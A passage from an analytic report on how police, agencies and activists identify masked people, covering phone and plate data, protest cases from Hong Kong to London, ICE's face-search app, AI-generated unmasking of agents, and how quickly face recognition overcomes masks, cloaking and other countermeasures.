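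The clips without a usable face include people who were too far away, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masks. Gait and body shape also did slightly worse on those clips. Poorer video therefore probably explains part of the difference.

FarSight also had a gallery of a kind police rarely have, with high-quality indoor photographs and video of each person from several angles rather than just a custody photograph. In a separate NIST test with one frontal photograph per person, FarSight missed 32% of people, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. If the gallery held only a frontal photograph, covering the face would leave the software very little to compare. There appears to be no public evidence that police use FarSight.

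### Phones, cars and companions

A phone regularly connects to nearby masts, and the network records these connections. *Carpenter v. United States*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2018, concerned a series of armed robberies of phone and electronics shops. The FBI obtained 127 days of records for Timothy Carpenter's phone. Each record located the phone only to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, which is much less precise than a camera. The records were still useful because they placed the same phone near four of the robberies.

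One of the first men arrested had led the FBI to Carpenter by confessing, naming 15 accomplices and handing over some of their phone numbers. Even someone who covers their face well can be identified by anyone who knows they were there.

Police can also use cars to find a suspect's associates without a picture of anyone's face. Flock offers a "convoy search" for vehicles that cameras frequently record together, according to the ACLU of South Dakota, a civil liberties group.

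Plate readers helped identify a masked gunman who killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island in December 2025. A witness told police about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Police used a network of plate-reading cameras to find it, then got a name from the rental company's records.

Flock is testing a tool that lets police search without starting from a suspect vehicle. *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED, whose reporters reconstructed the tool from exposed files. An officer can enter a place, a period and a pattern of behaviour, such as visits to three or more shops in three days. The tool returns matching people or vehicles, and can link a plate to names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers.

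People also publish evidence themselves. Court filings in another Philadelphia arson case include a selfie that a man took in front of a burning police car, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly man will serve five years in federal prison* (2023). It is unclear whether the selfie led police to him or only strengthened the case after they had identified him.

### One unguarded moment

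In the Brown case, pictures of the man renting the car showed clothes that matched the gunman's. His mask hid his face in the footage near the shooting, but not in pictures from another day.

Police can identify a masked person if they have one clear picture of the person's face and can reliably link it to the masked footage, for example through the same clothes, bag or car. The picture may come from a camera the person passed before putting on the disguise, so a disguise has to work everywhere police can find those same items.

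As with repeated passes by a camera, the risk grows with the amount of footage. Suppose someone's face is uncovered in 2% of the clips recorded in a day, perhaps because they lowered their mask to drink. If the clips are independent, a detective who collects 20 of them has a 33% chance of finding at least one that shows the face. With 100 clips, the chance is 87%. The true chances are probably lower, because several cameras may record the same moment when the mask is down.

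Changing clothes along with the mask removes the easiest way to match a person before and after the change, but investigators may still make the match through a tattoo, shoes, a companion or a phone. No study appears to have tested how often investigators can still follow someone who changes everything visible.

### What limits tracing

The staff time needed to identify someone is probably the greatest protection for people suspected of nothing serious. In Philadelphia, the FBI worked with two other federal agencies, the city police and the fire marshal's office on a case of two burned vehicles. Few forces would put in that much work to identify someone who had only attended a march. But software is reducing the work. Flock's search tool returns a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025).

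Gaps in the footage are harder to fix, because software can search only the video that police have obtained. A suspect may walk through a park or a building without cameras and come out in a different coat, and shops or householders may delete recordings before police ask for them.

The law protects some traces better than others. In Carpenter v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for a long record of a phone's movements. They don't need one to read a public review or Instagram post. Police can also buy personal information from data brokers. The ACLU of Maine argues that this bypasses legal checks and that Flock automates it by combining brokers' data with its license plate records. The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban such purchases, but it stalled in the Senate.

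Every extra step also adds a chance of error. If an investigation depends on five steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. Independent evidence, such as Blumenthal's tattoo, can make up for an uncertain step, but a second search for the same red jacket adds very little.

AI models that interpret video also make errors. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one case out of four, models could not identify basic details such as whether an officer had drawn a gun. Inferred links between vehicles are uncertain too. Constantin points out that the owners of two linked cars may not know each other, since two commuters who leave the same street at the same time every morning could look like a convoy.

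## What happened at protests

Protesters have more reason than most people to avoid being identified, and they have tried many of the countermeasures described so far. Their experience comes closest to showing how well these work in practice, but it is known mainly through arrests, court files and news reports, which give a distorted picture.

### Who leaves a record

Arrests of masked protesters produce court papers and headlines, but there is usually no public record when police fail to trace someone, so published cases make masks look less effective than they are. If police traced 50 of 1,000 bare-faced marchers and five of 1,000 masked ones, the masks would have cut the risk by 90%, but the public would hear about five people whose masks failed. The opposite mistake, described earlier, is to credit a mask when nobody was looking for its wearer.

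To measure how much covering their faces helped protesters, we would need to know how many did so, how many of them police tried to identify, and the same figures for protesters with uncovered faces. Nobody appears to have published these numbers for any protest.

The people who describe these cases also have reasons to exaggerate. Police may want to deter future marches, or to credit a camera with an identification that came from an informer. Companies want to sell software. Campaigners against surveillance may overstate what cameras can do, and people who recommend a countermeasure want to believe that it worked.

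Even the person arrested may not know how the police identified them. Mozur (2019) described a man seized by plainclothes officers at a Hong Kong shopping mall in July 2019. By his account, they waited until he had unlocked his phone before jumping on him, then tried to use his face to unlock it again. He was not sure how they had identified him, and the police would not discuss the case.

### Hong Kong in 2019

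The Hong Kong protests, which began in June 2019 over an extradition bill, are the best-known case of a crowd of people hiding their identities. Many protesters wore black clothes, masks and hard hats, and held up umbrellas to block cameras. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facial Recognition And Undercover Cops*, they also smashed cameras, used encrypted messaging apps and left paper metro tickets for one another so nobody had to use a traceable fare card.

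Protesters also shone green and blue laser pointers at police lines, which a widely shared tweet described as a way to defeat face recognition. Sam Samuels, a surveillance specialist and former British police officer, told BuzzFeed News that a laser could damage a camera's chip but was more likely just to spoil police photographers' view. Nobody appears to have tested how well this worked. A laser has to hit the lens to have any effect, so it offers little protection from cameras that the person holding it hasn't noticed.

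The Star's *Hong Kong police already have AI tech that can recognise faces* (2019), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, said police had been able to use an Australian company's face recognition software for at least three years. The software could match faces and number plates in video to a police database, but the sources did not know whether police were using it on the protests. The government had said in June that no department used automated face recognition in its camera systems. Both statements could be true, because police could have run recordings through separate software afterwards. The force refused to release any records about its use of face recognition.

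The government also held every resident's identity card photograph. The immigration department said it did not share these with the police.

The documented methods are more ordinary. Police admitted using undercover officers, one of whom helped with an arrest while dressed as a protester in a black shirt and yellow hard hat. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong protests* reported that police obtained court orders for a bus company's camera footage and fare-card records. The records gave only card numbers, so police still had to ask the card company for details. After protesters attacked a mainland Chinese reporter at the airport, three people were identified from media footage and later convicted, according to Wong.

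Hong Kong Free Press reported in *8 jailed for up to 3 years and 9 months* (2024) that police made more than 10,250 arrests and had charged over 2,900 people by early 2024. Many of the arrests in the first summer came at the end of street clashes, and a mask does not help someone officers have already caught.

The black outfit could also count against its wearer in court. South China Morning Post's *14 protesters found guilty of rioting near Beijing’s liaison office* reported that a judge inferred from the defendants' black clothes and equipment that they intended to take part. In another trial, a judge said that one man had used his outfit and gear, including a black mask, to show that he was a "comrade", but also that wearing black does not by itself make someone a protester (Hong Kong Free Press, *10 convicted of rioting near PolyU during 2019 Hong Kong demos*, 2023). Wong (2020), in *Hong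 Kong protests*, reported that the judge in a third trial acquitted six people because black clothes and being near the scene were not enough to convict them, and that five others were not convicted of rioting but faced jail for covering their faces one day after a mask ban took effect.

Clothes also helped identify a man accused of attacking people at Yuen Long station in July 2019. A judge had acquitted him, partly because his features differed from those of an attacker on camera. South China Morning Post's *Hongkonger convicted over 2019 Yuen Long riot after judge overturns acquittal* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning, citing an outfit found at his home that was similar to the attacker's and the times he had gone out and come back that night.

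### Moscow, Beijing and Tehran

Evidence that police used face recognition against protesters is much stronger for Moscow, where the metro's cameras have had it since 2020. Days after rallies in 2021 for the jailed opposition politician Alexei Navalny, police went to people's homes and cited camera footage. In 2022 they also stopped known activists in the metro on days when they expected protests. In a 2023 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and concluded that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Russian police rarely explain how they made a particular match, so in one man's case the European Court of Human Rights had to infer that they had used the technology.

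Wearing a mask only at rallies offers little protection from this system. Once police have an activist's name and photograph, perhaps from an earlier arrest, the system can recognise that person during a metro journey to work, so the activist would have to wear a mask on every trip.

In November 2022, a man in his twenties wore a balaclava and goggles to a protest in Beijing against COVID-19 restrictions. When he thought plainclothes officers were following him, he hid in some bushes and changed his jacket. He told The New York Times that police called him the next day and said they had detected his phone in the area. He had not told them where he lived, but officers were at his door 20 minutes later.

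His disguise may have worked against every camera he passed, since police told him only about the phone. This is his account of what police chose to tell him, and they may have had other evidence. Still, given how phone networks work, police more likely identified him through his phone than through software recognising a man in a balaclava and goggles.

In Iran, going without a headscarf became a form of protest after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022. Officials promised to use face recognition against women who did so, and in April 2023 police announced a camera campaign. By mid-June they said they had sent almost a million warning text messages to women seen without headscarves in cars.

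A car's number plate is enough to find its owner, so these messages are not evidence that face recognition worked. In 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described an app that let approved members of the public report a car's plate, which triggered a warning to the owner. The mission also reported face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university. A surgical mask might prevent a match there, but it would not stop someone from being identified by their car's plate.

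### The United States in 2020

American police used face recognition after the protests over George Floyd's killing, but the public learned about it only in pieces. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that six agencies had used it on pictures of people suspected of crimes during the unrest. In August 2020, New York police came to the home of Derrick Ingram, a protest organiser whom they accused of shouting into an officer's ear through a megaphone. Photographs taken outside showed an officer holding a document headed "Facial Identification Section Informational Lead Report", and without them the public might never have learned that face recognition was involved.

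The FBI found the masked woman in Philadelphia through her T-shirt and tattoo, and is not known to have run a face search. Both cases depended on pictures from social media. They show two ways police found people that summer, but not which was more common.

### Putting names to masked students

Since 2024, private groups in the United States have also tried to identify protesters. At a pro-Palestinian rally in New York in January 2025, a woman wore a mask and headscarf that left only her eyes visible. Within days, pictures of her whole face were circulating online with her name and employer. *Private groups work to identify, report student protesters for possible deportation*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says a small company claimed to have found her with its face search tool, NesherAI.

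The identification was probably correct. Groups that spread her picture said her employer had dismissed her, and someone at the company confirmed she had not worked there since early that year. This does not prove that the software found her, because pro-Israel groups were also asking supporters on campuses to report protesters. The woman declined to comment.

A demonstration for the Associated Press was less convincing. The tool's developer, Eliyahu Hawila, repeatedly stopped to change the code. He said this was because he had just added thousands of photographs from social media. The software eventually matched a fully masked protester to publicity pictures of a New York artist, but the report includes no independent confirmation that the protester was the artist.

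Nobody has published an error rate for NesherAI. In the eye-recognition tests described earlier, software did well on sharp close-ups and much worse on pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions. A video still from a march is usually closer to the second kind. But unlike a street camera, Hawila could choose the best frame, look through several possible matches and check them against other information online. A few successes among many attempts would also be enough to get publicity.

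Betar, a right-wing Jewish group, said it had used the tool to identify some of the people on a list it gave the government for deportation. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said its immigration agency was not working with Betar. The Boston Globe's *Outside groups claim their lists guide ICE acts* examined a list of 77 people that Betar had briefly posted, and found that it gave the wrong universities for some students and included people who were not in the country. It is unclear whether face search caused any of these errors.

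Sworn testimony points to a simpler source of names, a website called Canary Mission that profiles critics of Israel. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that carries out most deportations, set up a team to investigate student protesters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends with Court's Ruling to Come* reports that the team relied mainly on Canary Mission and wrote about 200 reports from the site's list of 5,000 people. Peter Hatch, an ICE official, testified that over 75% of his unit's deportation referrals began with names from the site, according to JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list* (2025). Hatch also said that investigators dropped most leads when they found no link to protests, First Amendment Watch reports.

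Wearing a mask at a march would have done little to protect a student who was already on such a list, perhaps for signing a letter or giving a speech.

### Face recognition on immigration agents' phones

ICE agents can also identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. An app called Mobile Fortify then searches government records for a match. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes an email telling officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that the app links databases from the State Department, the border agency, the FBI and the states.

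The government has given conflicting accounts of how reliable the app is. ICE told lawmakers that a result was a "definitive" determination of immigration status and should outweigh a birth certificate. But DHS describes the output as "possible matches". EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) points out that the border agency, which developed the app, does not treat face recognition as conclusive either.

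During a 2025 raid in Oregon, agents scanned a detained woman, and the app returned two different names. Both were wrong, according to an official's testimony in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The coalition's letter also cites a report that ICE relied on a biometric match when it mistakenly decided that a US citizen could be deported. No public data show how often such errors happen.

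People who watch or film ICE operations say that agents use face recognition on them too. The reporter Sheera Frenkel told KQED that she had spoken to just over a dozen people whom agents had addressed, or had told that face recognition had identified them. In January 2026, a border agent near Minneapolis reportedly told an observer that face recognition had identified them. Three days later, the observer lost membership of Global Entry, a fast-track scheme for travellers. AI Incident Database's *United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* lists the case as an allegation. In July, three observers sued DHS, saying that it had recorded them illegally and removed them from fast-track travel schemes, according to Kansas Press Association's *Lawsuit alleges Homeland Security targeted people observing, protesting immigration agents* (2026).

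Losing membership is good evidence that the government had identified someone, because it had to find their record to cancel it, but it does not show how. Michael Khalili, an observer from Minneapolis, lost his membership the day after a tense encounter with officers. Officers had photographed both him and his car during such encounters, so either could have identified him. NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) reports that the government restored his membership after a journalist asked about the case.

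An incident in Portland, Maine, suggests more clearly that agents identified someone through a number plate. Xenia Pantos stopped to watch federal agents while driving their spouse's car, and saw an agent photographing another observer's plate. Hours later, a man called the spouse from a blocked number, according to NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026). If agents had searched for Pantos's face, they would probably have called Pantos rather than the car's owner.

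Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) describes a video in which four officers photograph a driver who had been warning people about ICE. It is impossible to tell from the video whether they were using the facial recognition app, planning to search the pictures later or just trying to frighten him.

A mask gives less protection against a phone held at arm's length than against a street camera. The app can also read fingerprints through the phone's camera, so even a complete face covering may not protect someone agents have detained.

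### Activists and the masks of ICE agents

Many ICE agents cover their faces, which the agency says protects them and their families from harassment. This has led activists to try to identify agents with face search. The best-known project, ICE List, is run by Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist in the Netherlands.

Skinner's method adds a step in which an AI model uses a screenshot of a masked agent to generate a picture of what the whole face might look like. Volunteers then put this picture into search engines such as PimEyes, which look for similar faces online. In *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, Ng reports Skinner's claims that this works if at least 35% of the face is visible and that the group had named at least 20 masked agents. Skinner also acknowledged that about 60% of the results were wrong matches.

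Volunteers check the results before publishing a name, so the error rate on the site should be lower than 60%. How much lower depends on how well they check. Suppose that, out of 100 results, 40 are right and 60 are wrong. If the volunteers kept 90% of the right results and let through 10% of the wrong ones, they would publish 36 correct names and six false ones, so one published name in seven would identify the wrong person. It is not known how well the volunteers actually check, and ICE would not comment on whether the names were accurate.

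The generated picture is the weak point because the original image shows only the agent's eyes and forehead. The model fills in the nose, mouth and jaw based on other people's faces, which makes the picture look complete without adding any information about the agent. A search engine can't distinguish the real features from the invented ones, so it may return someone who resembles the invented ones. American police made similar searches with altered photographs and artists' sketches, according to a 2019 Georgetown study that Ng cites.

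In January 2026, after an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people online spread AI-generated pictures of the masked agent's face together with the name Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that at least two men of that name with no connection to the shooting became targets of public anger. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that one of them owned a gun shop in Missouri. Nobody knows where the name came from, so this may not have been a face search error, but the pictures made the false name more believable.

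In Ara's *The activist who exposed US immigration agents*, Skinner later claimed to have identified about a hundred agents using AI, with the help of some 200 volunteers. Migrant Insider reports that the list already held about 2,000 names when a leak in January 2026 more than tripled it. If both figures are right, AI supplied about one name in 20 before the leak and fewer than one in 60 after it. A mask was useless to most agents on the list because someone had access to staff records.

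In Hong Kong, police stopped wearing identification badges and protesters began exposing officers' identities online, according to Privacy International's *Hong Kong protesters and police engage in digital arms race*.

### London in 2026

London's Metropolitan Police did not use live face recognition at protests until 2026. Their commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said they had not used it at the Unite the Kingdom rally in September 2025 because people might feel it had a "chilling effect", according to BBC's *Met chief*. Police could still pursue people after the rally, and Rowley said officers would make 50 more arrests in addition to the 24 they had already made.

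The force changed its approach for the next Unite the Kingdom march, on 16 May 2026. It put live facial recognition cameras in the borough of Camden, where people were likely to pass on their way there, but not on the route or at the assembly points. It said it had intelligence about a possible threat to public safety. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026) reports that about 4,000 officers were on duty across central London that day.

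There appear to be no public figures on how many faces the cameras scanned at the march, how many alerts they raised or how many people avoided them. The force had named the borough in advance, so anyone worried about the cameras could have come from another direction. At a pro-Palestinian march on the same day, police arrested a woman who appeared to have refused to take off her mask, according to LADbible. Her mask drew an officer's attention at a march where the force had not announced any live cameras.

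Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that the Metropolitan Police began testing face recognition on handheld devices with 100 officers in November 2026. If officers take these devices to protests, they could scan people the cameras missed.

### Live or later, alone or together

The cases differ most in when police or activists identified people, and in how many others had covered their faces.

| Case | Who was covered | When identification came | Best-supported route to a name | Evidence that face recognition was used |
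|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2019 | Much of the crowd | On the spot and later | Arrest, press footage | Police had software, but its use is unproven |
| Moscow, from 2020 | Few, on ordinary journeys | Later, or before a protest | Metro cameras | Strong, from many court cases |
| Beijing, 2022 | One man in the account | Next day | Phone | None in the account |
| Iran, from 2022 | Few | Later | Number plates | Official statements |
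| United States, 2020 | Some of the crowd | Later | Social media pictures | A police document and a federal audit |
| Students, 2025 | Some protesters | Later | Public lists of activists | The developer's claims |
| ICE observers, 2025–26 | Unclear | On the spot or within days | Face or number plate | Agents' reported remarks |
| ICE agents, 2025–26 | Many agents | Later | Leaked staff records | Activists' claims |
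| London, May 2026 | Few | Live | None published | Police announcement, no results |

In these cases, there is no record of a live camera recognising a masked person at a protest. Masks may work against live cameras, but police have rarely said they were using such cameras on a masked crowd, so there have been few chances to find out. Most of the known identifications were made after the protest, when investigators could choose the best picture and combine it with other evidence.

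Masking as a group protects people in a way that masking alone cannot, because their clothes don't distinguish them from each other. If a video shows a figure in black throwing a brick, the clothes leave 1,000 suspects when 1,000 people nearby are dressed the same way, but only ten when ten are. The Hong Kong trials show the limit of this protection. A prosecutor who wants to prove only that someone took part in a riot does not need to know who threw the brick, and the shared outfit may help prove that the person took part.

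The ICE agents had the strongest form of collective masking, because their employer allowed it and had no interest in naming them. Activists trying to identify them had to work from public photographs and could not demand phone records or search homes. Even so, the agents stayed anonymous only as long as nobody who knew their names disclosed them.

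## How quickly operators improve their systems

Printed snoods lost most of their effect when researchers ran the same videos through newer software, but police still using software from 2020 would not have benefited. The adaptation lag has three parts: the time until someone develops an algorithm that overcomes the countermeasure, the time until an operator installs it, and the time until the operator runs it on old recordings. Only the first two matter to someone trying to get past a live camera.

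### Training software on covered faces

Developers do not need photographs of people in masks to train software to recognise them. They can draw masks on some of the labelled photographs they already have, then train the network on the mixture. Training then works as it does for bare faces, except that the score for two photographs *x* and *y* becomes

s(f(x), f(m(y)))

where *f* is the network that produces the template, *m* is the step that draws the mask, and *s* is the similarity score. The network comes to depend more on the features that a mask leaves visible.

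This works best for disguises that software can imitate. A mask is easy to draw on a photograph, but the glare from a lit hat brim changes with distance, skin tone and the camera's exposure, which may be one reason the halo hat kept its effect in the retest.

Another method computes a second template from the eye region alone and uses it when the software detects a mask. Custody photographs already show the eyes, so the operator can compute these templates without photographing anyone again. In the small tests described earlier, the eyes alone did worse than the whole masked face at a strict threshold, which suggests that combining the two templates would work better than using the eye template alone.

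Companies claimed very early in the pandemic that they could recognise people wearing masks. In March 2020 Reuters reported that Hanwang, a Chinese company, had started work in January and said it could now identify about 95% of people in masks, compared with 99.5% of people without them. The company said it had used about 6 million pictures of unmasked faces and a much smaller number of masked ones.

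NIST's independent tests, reported in November 2020, showed that Idemia's July 2020 algorithm recognized masked faces far better than its October 2019 version. The best algorithm in the report, Deepglint's, dated from 2019, so there was no lag for the leading developer.

Developers of face recognition probably adapted to masks nearly as quickly as they will adapt to any countermeasure. Masks kept customers from unlocking phones and passing through gates, which gave every developer a reason to hurry. Developers have less reason to adapt to dusty goggles, because hardly any customer needs software that recognises people wearing them.

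### Software that flags a disguise

An operator can also look for the disguise itself and have staff check the person wearing it. Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam (2026), in *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*, built software to detect realistic disguises that use cosmetics, latex or silicone. One network examines the whole face. Separate networks then examine seven regions, such as the nose and each cheek, and the software gives more weight to the regions that most influenced the first network's decision.

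The researchers collected 853 pictures of disguised people and 719 of undisguised people from the web and social media. The detector's equal error rate was 9.8%. Many of the disguise pictures came from the pages of professional makeup artists, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise their style of photography.

That error rate is much too high for use on a street. If ten people in a crowd of 10,000 wore such disguises, the detector would flag about nine of them and 975 others. The detector would be more useful at a passport gate, where staff can examine travellers more closely, one at a time.

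T-shirts printed with faces are easier to detect. Ibsen and colleagues compare the height of the lowest face in the picture with the top of the person's body, because a printed face is on the chest rather than near the top of the body. This rule separated all 1,608 presentations of these shirts from 152 ordinary ones, whereas the best earlier method had an equal error rate of about 12.5%.

The rule was designed for border gates, where someone might cover their own face and present the one printed on their shirt as their identity. It assumes that only one person is in view. In a crowd, a child standing beside a tall adult would look like an attack unless the software matched each face to its body. The rule also needs a person detector to find the wearer, and an adversarial pattern on the same shirt might prevent that. No test appears to have combined a printed face with an adversarial pattern.

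### Waiting for police to install it

British police search custody photographs through the Police National Database, which has offered face recognition since 2014, according to Wilding and Boffey. The database received a new algorithm in 2021, and Home Office tests the following year reportedly showed a seven-fold increase in correct matches. If both algorithms faced the same searches, the old one found at most one in seven of the people it should have found. Someone who thought a scarf had protected them from a database search in 2019 may have been missed because the algorithm was poor.

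UKAuthority's *Department begins procurement to support police use of facial biometrics against database* describes a £4.6 million Home Office contract for new matching software, with a target of 2019. The 2021 update came two years after that target, but it is unclear whether it resulted from this contract.

The 2021 update probably installed version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, about a year after its 2020 release. Police then kept that version while Cognitec released versions up to 5.9. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that one of the updates they missed completely replaced the face-finding step, which many makeup designs try to defeat. Cognitec (2025) claims that its October 2025 release improved matching most for faces turned as far as profile. If the vendor is right, turning away from the camera gives less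 protection against the new version than against the one British police had.

The National Physical Laboratory tested both the old software, from Cognitec, and its intended replacement, an algorithm from Idemia. Its reports, *Facial Recognition Technologies* and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, are dated October 2025. But police chiefs had early results on Cognitec in September 2024, and Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that ministers learned in October 2024 that those results showed bias. In both tests, the scientists used 3,513 clear photographs to search for 401 recruited people in a gallery of about 180,000 pictures.

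| Result | Cognitec 5.5 | Idemia |
|---|---|---|
| Right person ranked first | 99.9% | 100% |
| Missed, at a threshold with no false matches | 8.1% | 0% |
| Strangers wrongly matched, at a threshold that misses 1% | 2.7% | 0% |

The old software was already almost perfect when the photographs were clear and a detective read a ranked list. It differs from newer software in how widely it separates the scores of true and false matches. With Idemia's algorithm, no false match scored above 3,051, and 99% of true matches scored at least 6,040. A disguise would have to cut most people's scores roughly in half to bring them into the range of false matches. Cognitec's true and false scores overlapped even without a disguise.

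The margin also varied between people. At Cognitec's strictest published threshold, the software missed 17% of pictures of Black men and 1% of pictures of Asian men, so a disguise that lowered everyone's score by the same amount would have protected some people more than others.

Neither test included masks or other disguises, and the faces were whole, in focus and large in the frame. The tests therefore cannot show how much better the new algorithm would do on a covered face.

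The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) confirms that the Idemia algorithm was still awaiting deployment in December 2025, nearly five and a half years after Idemia submitted an algorithm that handled masks well. The Home Office expected to switch in 2026, but there appears to be no public confirmation that it has. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a police inspectorate report from November, which found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This finding fits the old software better than the new software, which showed no such difference at the laboratory's preferred settings.

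Some of this delay is justified. Templates from different algorithms are not comparable, so police have to compute new ones for more than 19 million photographs and choose a new threshold. Testing for bias before a national launch also takes time, and skipping it would harm people the software wrongly matched.

Some other operators have been slower, and others faster. Police in New South Wales used a Cognitec algorithm from 2011 until early 2025, repeatedly declined updates and never paid for updates or support, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police face questions on use of facial recognition algorithm from 2011*. By contrast, Corsight changed the live recognition software used in Essex within little more than a year of the Cambridge test. Someone in a disguise cannot tell how quickly a camera's operator updates its software.

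### Why a recording favours the operator

A live camera has a few seconds to recognise a passer-by with the software it is running that day. As long as police keep a recording, they can search it again with every new version of the software. Someone who gives up a disguise after learning that it has stopped working may therefore still be identified in last year's footage.

Suppose 100 masked people whose photographs are in a police gallery walk past a camera in 2026, and the software misses 60 of them. Suppose also that a version installed in 2028 would miss 40 of the same 100 people, and one installed in 2031 would miss 25. If each version also recognises everyone the previous one did, police who keep the footage can name 35 of the 60 people missed in 2026 by 2031.

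The gallery also changes. A marcher with no custody photograph in 2026 may be arrested for something else in 2029, and police can then compare the old footage with the new photograph.

Staff can sometimes overcome a disguise without new software. Cognitec's program lets an operator mark the eyes by hand and repeat the search. National Physical Laboratory scientists did this for 28 pictures that had given odd results, including some in which the program had not found the eyes. A disguise that works only by preventing detection or alignment could therefore fail once a detective marks the eyes by hand.

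However, better software cannot recover parts of a face that the camera did not record. If a mask covered someone's mouth and jaw, a new model can only make better use of the eyes and forehead. A disguise that hides a lot of the face should therefore stay effective longer than one that leaves the face visible and exploits flaws in the software.

### The test of photo cloaking

Photo cloaking is the clearest test of this difference because it does not hide the face. It slightly alters a photo before the owner posts it online, so that recognition software computes a misleading template. If a company adds the altered photo to its gallery, a later street photo of that person should not match it. The owner cannot change the cloaking once the operator has the photo, just as someone recorded in a disguise cannot change the disguise afterward.

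Shan, Wenger and colleagues released the best-known cloaking tool, Fawkes, in 2020. They reported that it protected people more than 95% of the time in their experiments, and every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They found that an operator who knew nothing about cloaking could wait for better recognition models, which would defeat the cloaking on pictures collected earlier. Without waiting, an operator with a copy of the tool could cloak its own pictures, train a model to ignore the changes, and detect which pictures online were cloaked.

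"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" argues that people who cloak their photos can't keep responding to operators' improvements, as they could in an ordinary arms race. The makers of a cloaking tool can improve it for new photos, but they can't change the photos an operator has already collected. If any later model defeats the cloaking on those photos, the operator can use them to identify people.

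Defenders of cloaking can reply that no privacy tool lasts forever, and the Fawkes paper did not claim to be future-proof. Delay has some value because faces age, a company may close or lose interest, and retraining models raises an operator's costs. This is a good reply for someone who needs protection for a few months, but not for someone whose photographs may stay in a gallery for 20 years, because that person cannot withdraw them when the protection fails.

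The same reasoning applies to recordings of people in disguise, except that they have the advantage that a mask keeps part of the face out of the recording, whereas a cloaked photograph still contains the whole face.

### What limits a second search

Deletion is the firmest limit, because a better algorithm has nothing to compare if police have erased either the footage or the person's custody photograph. Essex Police's 31-day limit on keeping ordinary video would protect most passers-by from software introduced a year later, but not a suspect whose footage the force keeps as evidence.

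Rules for custody photographs differ within Britain. Police Scotland removes people's pictures from the national database if they were arrested but not convicted, unless they have other convictions, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, report that the database includes many people whom police never charged. Inspectors also found photographs that forces should have deleted.

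Searches work less well when either the submitted image or the database photograph is poor. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found staff had submitted blurred images and images with several faces. In Scotland, the custody photographs are often low quality, so a search can miss someone whose picture is in the database. Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24 produced only 57 matches or leads (1.5%).

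CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's summary of the inspectors' report, reports that 74% of 291,341 British searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. This figure and the Scottish one probably differ because they count different things. Software can nearly always suggest a lookalike if the threshold is low enough, while the Scottish figure seems to count only results that staff found useful.

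Staff time is probably not a major limit on rerunning old searches. If police repeated all 291,341 searches with a new algorithm and 74% again returned someone, staff would have about 216,000 results to check. At five minutes each, that would take 18,000 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year. There appears to be no public evidence that British police have rerun old searches on this scale after an upgrade, so we don't know how long this last part of the lag usually takes.

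### The lag for each countermeasure

Operators rarely publish when they install new software, so the lags below cover only the time until software existed that could overcome the countermeasure. The time to installation is additional. A question mark means that a date or lag is uncertain.

| Countermeasure | First use | First effective answer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup against early face detectors | 2010 | Neural network detectors, 2013–2016 | 3 to 6 years |
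| Ordinary mask | Early 2020, for mass use | Best algorithm, 2019; others from July 2020 | None to about 6 months |
| Photo cloaking | 2020 | Newer and retrained models, 2021 | About 1 year |
| Leuven printed pattern | 2019 | YOLOv5, 2020 (?) | 1 year (?), though it still had some effect on the later YOLOv8 |
| Printed snoods | 2021 (?) | Newer open models, by January 2024 | Up to 3 years (?) |
| Lit halo hat | 2021 (?) | None found by January 2024 | Unknown |
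| T-shirt with a printed face, used to impersonate | Unknown | Position check, 2026, in the laboratory only | Unknown |
| Latex or silicone disguise | Before face recognition | Partial: detector with about 10% error, 2026 | Decades (?) |
| Whispering | Before speaker recognition | Partial: newer neural networks, by 2026 | Decades (?) |
| Stone in the shoe | Unknown | No test of the countermeasure | Unknown |

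## Laws and police powers against face coverings

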